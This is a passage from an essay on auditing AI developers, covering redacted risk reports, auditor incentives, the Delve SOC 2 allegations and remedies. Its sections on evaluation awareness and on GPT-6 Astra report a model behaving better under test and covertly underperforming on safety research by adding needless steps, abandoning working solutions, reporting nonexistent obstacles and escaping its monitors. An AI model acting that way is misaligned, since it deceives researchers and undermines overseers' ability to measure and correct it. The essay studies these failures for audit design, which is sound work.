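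METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. METR also said that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Anthropic has since said in a securities filing that it has crossed the threshold, a judgment based partly on what it expects from its next models.

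The public sentence was consistent with the company's best estimate, so an auditor checking only its accuracy might have passed it. But the sentence misled readers by leaving out how close the estimate was and how unsure the company was about it. Only someone who had read both versions could have pointed this out.

A report without redactions can be based on less evidence than a heavily redacted one. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) used only the company's internal report as evidence. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing. These METR reviewers had far less access than the team that studied acceleration, so Anthropic had less to remove.

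A company can also withhold evidence without redacting anything. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied heavily on internal tests and a staff survey, but only summarized the survey's results. METR noted that Anthropic had not asked it to comment on specific redactions, and METR did not assess whether omitting the underlying material was appropriate. In May, METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because the survey's small sample and its framing made it weak evidence of risk.

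### Systems that behave differently under test

Deeper access to a company's files doesn't help if the system behaves unusually well whenever somebody tests it. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is probably in a test. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI as reporting that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of it than GPT-6 Astra did. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

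Suppose an agent leaks confidential text in 5 percent of real tasks, but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises 90 percent of tests. In 1,000 test tasks, it will fail to recognise about 100 and leak in about five of those. The auditor will measure a leak rate of about 0.5 percent, a tenth of the true rate. Running 10,000 tasks would make the estimate more precise, but it would still be about a tenth of the true rate.

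Auditors can build more realistic tests, for example from records of real tasks, and compare the results with logs of ordinary use. With white-box access, they can also look for internal signs that a model recognises the test. Brundage and colleagues expect auditors at AAL-2 to use some access to a model's internals to investigate sandbagging, in which a model performs below its real ability.

### GPT-6 Astra's covert underperformance

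In November 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without telling the researchers. The subject of the work seems to have triggered this, rather than awareness of being tested, but an auditor faces a similar problem because the model's results understate what it can do.

OpenAI's staff first noticed GPT-6 Astra's abnormal behaviour on 20 August, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a Chinese news account of the report. Astra added unnecessary preliminary steps, abandoned solutions that worked and reported obstacles that didn't exist. One project studying sabotage by AI models made no progress for days, then moved quickly when the researcher switched models.

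To measure the effect, OpenAI made pairs of coding tasks that differed only in the names in the code, the comments and the documentation. One version looked like safety research and the other like research on making models more capable. OpenAI then scored the work against a list of items that Astra couldn't see. Astra completed about 10 percent of the items in the safety version and about 16 percent in the capability version. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap.

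OpenAI then removed certain runs to see what might explain the gap of six percentage points.

| Runs removed | Remaining gap |
|---|---|
| None | 6 points |
| Open refusals | 5 points |
| Also runs in which Astra's reasoning contained a decision to withhold help | 4.7 points |
| Also runs in which its reasoning contained even brief ethical doubt | 0.75 points |

This links the gap to ethical doubt but doesn't prove that doubt caused it. Astra may express doubt more often in runs that are already going badly, and removing those runs would shrink the gap even if the doubt had no effect. Doubt is still a plausible cause, because telling the model to be careful widened the gap by half. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was trying to hide its abilities or obstruct safety research as part of a plan, though it can't rule out motives that the model never wrote down.

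According to passages quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, OpenAI's monitors did not flag most of the sessions in which staff had noticed Astra underperforming. In most of these sessions, Astra's chain of thought contained no obvious decision to do less. In employees' everyday use, OpenAI found an explicit decision to withhold help silently in 0.25 percent of safety requests and 0.11 percent of capabilities requests. It says these figures may be a lower bound, because the experiment showed that the model can underperform without writing down such a decision.

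The monitors could see much more than an ordinary customer, including the model's reasoning, but they still missed most of this behaviour. An auditor with only black-box access could have found the gap by writing pairs of similar tasks and comparing the results.

Looking for the cause did require deeper access. OpenAI tested versions saved during training and found that the gap had grown from almost nothing to six points during reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its attempts. In certain tests, one automatic scorer had given higher scores to silent underperformance than to either open refusal or full completion. The gap disappeared when OpenAI subtracted the changes that one training dataset had made to the weights, but neither result established the cause.

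The finding also affects auditors who use AI models in their work. METR mostly used its free access to Anthropic's models for data analysis. OpenAI's result concerns Astra, not Claude, but an auditor could reasonably give part of any such analysis to another developer's model and check whether the answers agree.

### The case for confidentiality

Developers have good reasons to keep some evidence private besides protecting unfixed security flaws and test questions. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions. He wrote that details of what drives the speed-up are commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the risks that METR worries about. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to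 check.

This argument is strong for research methods, which a competitor could copy, but much weaker for conclusions and the company's confidence in them. A rival would have gained little from learning in August that Anthropic thought it might have passed its own threshold. The argument also supports giving auditors more access, since a company that can't publish its evidence needs an outsider to read it.

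### Letting auditors see secrets safely

Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on the company's premises and under a strict non-disclosure agreement. This limits leaks, but the other auditors have to trust their colleagues' reading. For material too sensitive to show anyone outside the company, an AI system could analyse it and give the auditors a summary. After OpenAI's findings about Astra, auditors would want to test such a system on documents whose contents they already know.

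Gomez and colleagues list tiered access, limits on how long or how fast auditors can use the data, and clean rooms. In a clean room, the developer puts data or a model on isolated computers. Auditors can run their own analyses there, but they can take out only results that somebody has checked for secrets. An auditor could then recalculate a figure such as METR's 1.9 without taking the underlying scores. But the developer chooses what to put in the room, so auditors need an independent source, such as computing records, to find out what is missing. If the developer also checks the results, it can block an embarrassing finding by calling it confidential.

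Different readers can also receive different versions of an audit report. Brundage and colleagues propose giving the full text to the company's board and executives, and sometimes to regulators, and a summary or redacted version to the public. At AAL-3, an oversight body would receive the unredacted reports and could inspect the audit itself. For METR's assessment, a second team could read the evidence that was redacted and say publicly whether it supports a doubling. Competitors would learn nothing new, and the public would no longer depend on one organisation's judgement.

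The auditor should also approve the public summary. Otherwise the board could read "plausibly above two" while the public reads "not yet two", as happened with Anthropic's risk report.

### Internal audit

A company can avoid much of the secrecy problem by having its own employees do the audit. Internal audit is standard in banks and listed companies. The head of internal audit reports directly to the board, so the managers being audited can't easily suppress the findings, and the audit staff are supposed to have unrestricted access to internal information. Gomez and colleagues argue that leading AI developers should consider internal audit, particularly because outside assessments in 2025 mostly covered particular models and security controls, and rarely company-wide governance.

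Internal auditors can return to a problem every week and may hear about models that the company uses only internally. They are also useful when an outside audit would come too late. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that a major model appears about every 110 days, so three could be released between annual audits.

Internal auditors are less independent than outside auditors because they work for the company they examine, and the public seldom sees their reports. Reporting to the board helps only if the board is willing to act against the executives, which may be difficult in a company that its founders control. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires companies that sign it to assign responsibility for assurance about how they manage systemic risks and to report the results to the board or an equivalent body, but it does not require an outsider to do the work.

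Gomez and colleagues see advantages in having an internal head of audit work with outside specialists. Employees could examine the most sensitive material while the specialists test the rest. Outsiders can also check the internal reviewers' work, as METR did in March 2026, when Anthropic gave it a draft of an internal team's review of the sabotage report. An outsider who reads such a draft can see which objections the company's staff raised and whether the published report addresses them.

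## Independence, incentives and false reports

An outside auditor doesn't take orders from the managers of the company it audits, but usually depends on them for income. The company chooses the auditor, pays the fee and can hire a different one next year. It wants a clean report quickly because some customers won't sign a contract without one. Those customers rely on the report but have no say in choosing the auditor.

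Suppose an audit firm earns $20,000 a year after costs from a software vendor that would normally stay for four more years. The firm discovers that the vendor's AI agent often sends email without the required approval. If reporting this makes the vendor 30 percentage points more likely to leave, it costs the firm $24,000 on average (0.3 × $80,000). If the firm leaves the problem out, there is a 1 percent chance that somebody exposes the false report. Exposure would cost the firm $1 million in penalties and lost clients, so the average cost is $10,000. Leaving the problem out is therefore more profitable on average unless the chance of exposure is above 2.4 percent.

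Many auditors would report the failure anyway, but these incentives can weaken audits even when no one lies. An auditor can draw a smaller sample, or take an engineer's word where a test was possible. A firm that works this way can charge less and finish sooner, so it will tend to win clients from more careful firms.

The conflict gets worse when a middleman supplies the clients. Many companies prepare for a SOC 2 examination with software that collects the evidence, and the software's seller often refers them to an accounting firm. If one seller supplies 50 of an auditor's 60 clients, a single harsh report could put 50 fees at risk. Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements* lists contract terms that threaten an auditor's independence, including deadlines set by the seller, the seller's right to sit in on the audit, and a package price that lets the seller decide the audit fee. Some contracts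 also require the auditor to pay the seller for access to the evidence.

### The allegations against Delve

Delve sells software meant to get companies through SOC 2 and similar examinations quickly. Two MIT dropouts founded it in 2023, and it reached a valuation of $300 million, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026). In March 2026, an anonymous author who claims to work for a former client accused the company of producing fake audit reports.

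In December 2025, somebody emailed hundreds of Delve's clients to say that a spreadsheet with links to their reports was open to the public. Delve's chief executive, Karun Kaushik, confirmed that a document with links to draft audit reports had been public, blamed human error and assured clients that their reports were still valid. DeepDelver (2026), in *Delve*, then analysed 494 SOC 2 reports from the leak and found the same sentence about security software on staff computers in 493 of them.

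That number is the most striking in the case, but other evidence is stronger. The sentence comes from the part of the report where a company describes its own system, and companies that start from the same template will share sentences. Reports by unconnected auditors also share wording, such as the nearly identical warnings in the reports on METR and CDCK.

The test results are much harder to explain. All 259 Type II reports in the leak gave the same reason for not testing the control on security incidents, with the same word missing from the sentence. All 259 also stated that the client had made no significant changes to key staff or their roles. If each client had a 5 percent chance of such a change, the chance that none of the 259 had one would be about 1 in 600,000 (0.95^259). Every report also stated that the auditor couldn't test the control that required cyber insurance, because no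 incidents had occurred. An auditor can check whether a company has insurance by asking for the policy.

DeepDelver also found drafts that already contained the auditor's opinion, tests and results while the spaces for the client's description, diagram and signature were still empty. The test results are harder to explain innocently than the opinion, because nobody had yet described the system being tested. The opinion could have been there for an innocent reason, since its wording is largely standard and an auditor can change a draft before signing. DeepDelver alleges that Delve wrote the conclusions and that accounting firms signed them without doing independent work. An investigator could check this by comparing the drafts with the signed reports and the auditors' working papers.

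Delve denies the allegations and, according to Inc., attributed the similarities to standard industry templates. In April, the founders called the posts a mix of fabricated claims, selected screenshots and data taken out of context. They described the episode as a cyberattack by someone who had bought Delve's service under false pretences, according to Hindustan Times' *Indian-origin founder breaks silence on allegations against startup Delve*. Kaushik also said that the company had grown too fast, apologised to customers and offered them free repeat audits by a new network of auditors. The startup accelerator Y Combinator, which had backed Delve, parted ways with it.

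The leaker may well have had bad motives, but this has little bearing on whether the reports are genuine. A more serious weakness is that the analysis comes from one anonymous author. The accountant Blake Oliver wrote that he had not verified the allegations but that they were specific enough to take seriously. His *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam* also points out that it's unclear who should investigate. State boards license accountants, the AICPA sets the standards, and the US Securities and Exchange Commission usually gets involved only when public companies are affected.

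A class action in a Texas federal court names Delve as a defendant. According to ComplianceHub.Wiki, the plaintiffs allege in a complaint amended on 5 April 2026 that Delve fabricated at least 494 compliance reports. The site stressed that the claims were unproven and that no court had found any defendant liable. The number matches DeepDelver's count of SOC 2 reports, so the complaint probably isn't independent evidence.

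DeepDelver's account of being a client, if true, also shows how the incentives work. Delve first asked for $15,000, then dropped its price to $6,000 and added an ISO 27001 certification and a penetration test. DeepDelver's company adopted security policies that it knew were inaccurate because it had no time to rewrite them. Quite a few customers accepted the resulting report without reading it. A few sceptical customers asked for the penetration test and the risk assessment behind it, and they exposed more than the audit had. DeepDelver's company lost several deals because it couldn't defend its claims.

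Accountants had complained about this part of the market before DeepDelver's post. In the February 2026 Journal of Accountancy article *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility*, Terry O'Brien of Schellman described sellers whose reports were identical except for the client's logo. Schellman competes with the cheap firms, so it has an interest in criticizing them.

### LiteLLM

One of Delve's customers was LiteLLM, an open-source library that lets a program use many AI models through a single interface. LiteLLM displayed SOC 2 and ISO 27001 certifications obtained through Delve. In late March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of the library that stole passwords and access keys from computers that installed it. The attackers had obtained LiteLLM's publishing credentials through a compromised outside tool. LiteLLM's maintainers suspected that the tool was Trivy, a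 security scanner that ran in their build process.

The poisoned versions were available for only about 40 minutes, but thousands of systems downloaded them automatically. Mercor, which recruits experts to produce training data for AI developers, was among the victims, although it was not a Delve customer itself. An extortion group claimed to have taken about four terabytes of data from Mercor, including video interviews and passport images. Mercor then faced at least four class actions, according to SC Media's *Mercor subjected to several breach-related lawsuits*, and Meta paused its work with the company.

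There isn't much evidence that a false certificate caused the breach. Still, a careful auditor would have asked how LiteLLM releases new versions, who can publish them, and how it checks outside software. They might have noticed that a scanner could reach the publishing credentials, and LiteLLM might then have moved the credentials somewhere safer or required a second person to approve each release. Either step could have stopped this attack.

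However, SOC 2 doesn't prescribe those measures. A company can satisfy its auditor by reviewing its suppliers once a year and limiting publishing rights to a few engineers, and Trivy would have looked like a sensible choice in such a review. An annual examination also can't catch a 40-minute attack. A sound audit would probably have made the breach somewhat less likely but not ruled it out.

A false report does more harm to people who rely on it. Without the certifications, a cautious customer might have delayed LiteLLM's updates by a day or kept its most valuable keys off the machines that ran the library. The plaintiffs allege that Mercor relied on the certifications, but they still have to show that Mercor would have acted differently without them.

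LiteLLM later announced that it would recertify through Vanta, a competitor of Delve, and has since published an updated Type II report, according to LiteLLM's *Our Updated SOC 2 Type 2 Report Is Available*. The plaintiffs treat the switch as an admission that the old certifications were inadequate. That inference seems weak, since almost any company would replace a supplier accused of fraud, whether or not it believed the accusation.

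### AIUC's combined roles

AIUC has a different conflict of interest. It writes the AIUC-1 standard, tests the agents, accredits the auditors, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. Zack Korman has argued that this creates a conflict at every step, according to *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*. Nobody in this dispute alleges false reports.

Each role gives AIUC a reason to be lenient in another. If the tests are too hard, fewer vendors get certificates and fewer buy insurance. If an accredited auditor is too strict, AIUC can withdraw the accreditation or steer vendors to another firm. There is no sign that AIUC has done either, but outsiders would have trouble noticing if it had.

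AIUC's founders reply that the insurance gives AIUC the opposite incentive, because AIUC would bear losses on certified agents. This is a good argument, though a limited one. Zeltser compares AIUC to the credit rating agencies, which were paid by the issuers they rated and whose inflated ratings contributed to the 2008 financial crisis. Unlike an insurer, however, the agencies didn't have to pay investors when a highly rated bond defaulted. Combining inspection with insurance also has respectable precedents. Hartford Steam Boiler, for example, has done both for boilers since the nineteenth century.

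The strength of the argument depends on who suffers the harm. Suppose a vendor pays AIUC $50,000 a year for certification and insurance together. If the vendor's agent has a 10 percent chance of causing a $1 million claim each year, AIUC would lose an average of $50,000 a year by certifying it, so it has a strong reason to refuse. If the chance is 2 percent, AIUC would make an average of $30,000 a year before other costs, even though a buyer might consider the agent far too dangerous. If the agent leaks a client's secrets and the policy doesn't cover that client's losses, AIUC may lose nothing.

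The counter-incentive also disappears when a vendor gets certified but buys insurance elsewhere, and it weakens if AIUC passes most of its losses on to other insurers. AIUC could answer much of the criticism by publishing how many certified vendors it insures, what share of losses it keeps, and how often certified agents lead to claims.

The outside audit firms provide some separation, but less than they do under ISO/IEC 42001. Sensiba, for example, got its ISO/IEC 42001 accreditation from ANAB, an accreditation body that doesn't sell the certificates, but got its provisional AIUC-1 accreditation from AIUC. ISO/IEC's rules also bar certifiers from advising their own clients, so AIUC's practice of helping vendors look for gaps before it certifies them would at least raise questions under those rules. AICPA's partnership with AIUC brings in a much older institution, but it doesn't by itself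 separate AIUC's roles.

### Evidence from websites and factories

Other industries have tried letting companies buy their own certificates, and two studies measured what happened.

In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2009), the study of TRUSTe that Chan and colleagues cite, Benjamin Edelman checked several hundred thousand popular sites against ratings from SiteAdvisor, a service whose software visited sites, downloaded their programs and signed up for their mailing lists to see whether spam followed. About 5.4 percent of the sites with a TRUSTe seal were untrustworthy by this measure, compared with 2.5 percent of those without one. The gap remained when he looked only at complex commercial sites, which have more opportunities to misbehave.

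The study doesn't show that the seal made any site worse, and nearly 95 percent of certified sites were fine. SiteAdvisor also measured spam and harmful downloads, while the seal concerned privacy policies. The most likely explanation is adverse selection, since dubious sites could get a seal easily. The Better Business Bureau had stricter admission standards for its competing seal, and the sites it certified were slightly more trustworthy than average.

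Edelman's result also applies to AI certificates that a vendor can get without a serious test. It applies less well to AIUC-1, because a vendor whose agent leaks data at least has to get it through several hundred attacks or fix it. Someone could repeat Edelman's study for AI by comparing how often certified and uncertified agents of the same kind cause incidents, but vendors would first have to report incidents consistently.

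The evidence from factories is much better because it comes from a randomised trial. In Gujarat, India, certain polluting plants must hire a private auditor to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan changed the rules for some of these plants and described the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

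The trial lasted two years and included 473 plants. About half kept the old system, in which the plant chose and paid its auditor. For the other 233, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Engineers returned to a random sample of these plants soon after the audit to repeat the measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

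Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulate air pollution, when 59 percent actually did. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit, which suggests that auditors picked numbers that would pass. Under the new system, auditors were about 80 percent less likely to falsely report a reading as compliant. Some auditors worked under both systems and were more truthful under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

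The plants also cut their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations on average, and the worst polluters made most of the reduction. This is probably the most important result for anyone designing AI audits, because it shows that honest reports can change behaviour as well as improve the paperwork.

There are several reasons to expect a smaller effect for AI. Gujarat's regulator could punish plants that broke the limits, while a company that dislikes a voluntary AI audit can usually drop it. An auditor can measure smoke with an instrument and compare it with a legal limit, but has to use judgement to decide whether an agent's prompts and permissions are safe. The researchers also introduced random assignment, pooled payment and repeat checks together, so the trial can't show how much each would achieve alone. It does show that an audit market can appear to work for years while most of what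 it certifies is false.

### New York City's bias audit law

Companies may avoid audits even when a law requires them. New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, covers employers that use automated tools to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion. These employers must have an independent auditor test the tool for bias every year. They must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races, but the law sets no passing score.

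In *Null Compliance*, Lucas Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for audit summaries and notices. They found summaries for 18 employers (about 5 percent) and notices for 13. The other employers may not have broken the law, because it applies only if a tool substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and each employer decides for itself whether its tool does. The researchers called the result "null compliance" because an outsider can't tell whether an employer is hiding an audit or doesn't need one.

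An employer has good reason to decide that the law doesn't cover it. Publishing a summary that shows a large gap between groups may invite a discrimination suit, while the fines for not publishing start at $500. The few summaries that employers do publish may therefore show smaller gaps than average, and a researcher who used them to estimate bias in hiring software would probably underestimate it.

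The state comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025. The department responsible had received only two complaints about these tools in two years. Operators at the city's hotline sent three-quarters of the comptroller's test calls to the wrong place. The department had checked 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance, but the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

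Auditor independence was a fairly small part of the problem. For most employers, an auditor's honesty never mattered, because they could decide that the law didn't apply to them and almost nobody checked.

### Remedies

Accreditation is the most common remedy for auditors' conflicts of interest, but it mainly addresses competence. Accounting firms in AICPA's programme must have another accountant review their work once every three years, according to AICPA's *Peer Review Summary* (2025). The firm under review normally hires the reviewer, so the reviewer has the same conflict of interest as an auditor hired by the company it audits.

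The AICPA has tightened peer reviews of SOC 2 engagements. In May 2026, it warned reviewers that looking at a single engagement is often not enough. If a firm's timelines look unreasonable, reviewers may need to compare about five engagements from different partners and look for identical risk assessments, sample sizes and tests, according to Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*. For some firms, an expert also checks the reviewer's conclusions.

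Comparing a random sample of a firm's reports should catch a firm that issues the same report to everyone, but is much less likely to catch one that cheats only occasionally. If one in ten of a firm's reports is false, a random sample of five will include a false one only 41 percent of the time (1 − 0.9^5), and the reviewer still has to recognise it. A dishonest firm could also use an AI model to reword each report, so comparing text may soon stop working.

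In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the firms that audit public companies. It examines 50 to 60 audits a year at the largest firms and picks them by risk, according to National Law Review's *What Directors Should be Asking About the Audit and the Auditors Now*. It does not oversee SOC 2 reports. A similar independent body for AI audits could inspect working papers that buyers never see, including the evidence that companies redact from published reports.

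Inspections change little if no penalties follow. Oliver cites the audit firm BF Borgers, where the PCAOB found deficiencies in 29 of the 30 audits it inspected. The firm faced only minimal consequences for years before the Securities and Exchange Commission charged it over work used in more than 1,500 filings. The comptroller's findings in New York suggest that someone also needs to check the overseer's work.

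Under pooled payment, AI companies would pay into a fund that assigns auditors at random and pays them, as in Gujarat. This removes the client's main source of power over the auditor. It would be fairly easy to add where audits are compulsory, but in a voluntary market, a vendor that didn't like its assigned auditor could buy a different certificate. Random assignment also needs enough qualified auditors, and few firms can examine a leading developer in depth. Auditors can depend on companies for access as well as money. METR, for example, takes no payment from the companies it reviews but could still lose access to them, so a pool would work best alongside a guaranteed right of access.

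Rotating auditors makes each client less valuable to keep. If the vendor in the earlier example had to change auditors after one more year, honesty would cost the auditor only $6,000 on average (0.3 × $20,000), less than the $10,000 expected cost of silence. But the vendor would still choose the next auditor, and a reputation for leniency would help a firm win clients that had to leave other auditors. A new auditor also needs time to understand a complicated system. As a compromise, US law requires the lead partner on a public company's audit to rotate every five years but lets the firm stay.

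Disclosing the terms of an audit takes very little effort. AICPA's ethics code already requires auditors to disclose referral fees to the client, but the customer who reads the report needs that information at least as much. Auditors could also publish how many reports they sign and how many people do the work. If ten people each work 1,600 hours a year and together produce 500 Type II reports, they can spend an average of 32 hours on each, which is not much time to test a hundred or so controls.

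*Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* recommends that buyers ask about an audit firm's size, capacity and peer review results. Legal commentary on Mondaq suggests that buyers be suspicious when dozens of organisations report no incidents. A single buyer sees only one or two reports, though, so an overseer can notice this pattern much more easily.

Rechecking a sample of audits is probably the most promising remedy, because it directly raises the chance that someone exposes a false report. If an overseer rechecked 5 percent of reports and could always recognise a false one, staying silent would cost the auditor in the earlier example at least $50,000 on average, about twice as much as reporting honestly. At $10,000 per recheck, this would add only $500 to the average cost of an audit. AIUC's quarterly retests don't serve this purpose, because AIUC tested and certified those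 agents itself. A different tester, paid from a pool, could repeat a random sample of AIUC's tests.

A second tester who checks an auditor's report has to test the agent within days or use a saved copy of it. Otherwise, an auditor accused of a false report can plausibly reply that the agent was different when it was audited. Gujarat's engineers could return to a factory a few weeks later and expect to find the same chimney, but a vendor may have changed its agent's prompt twice by then.
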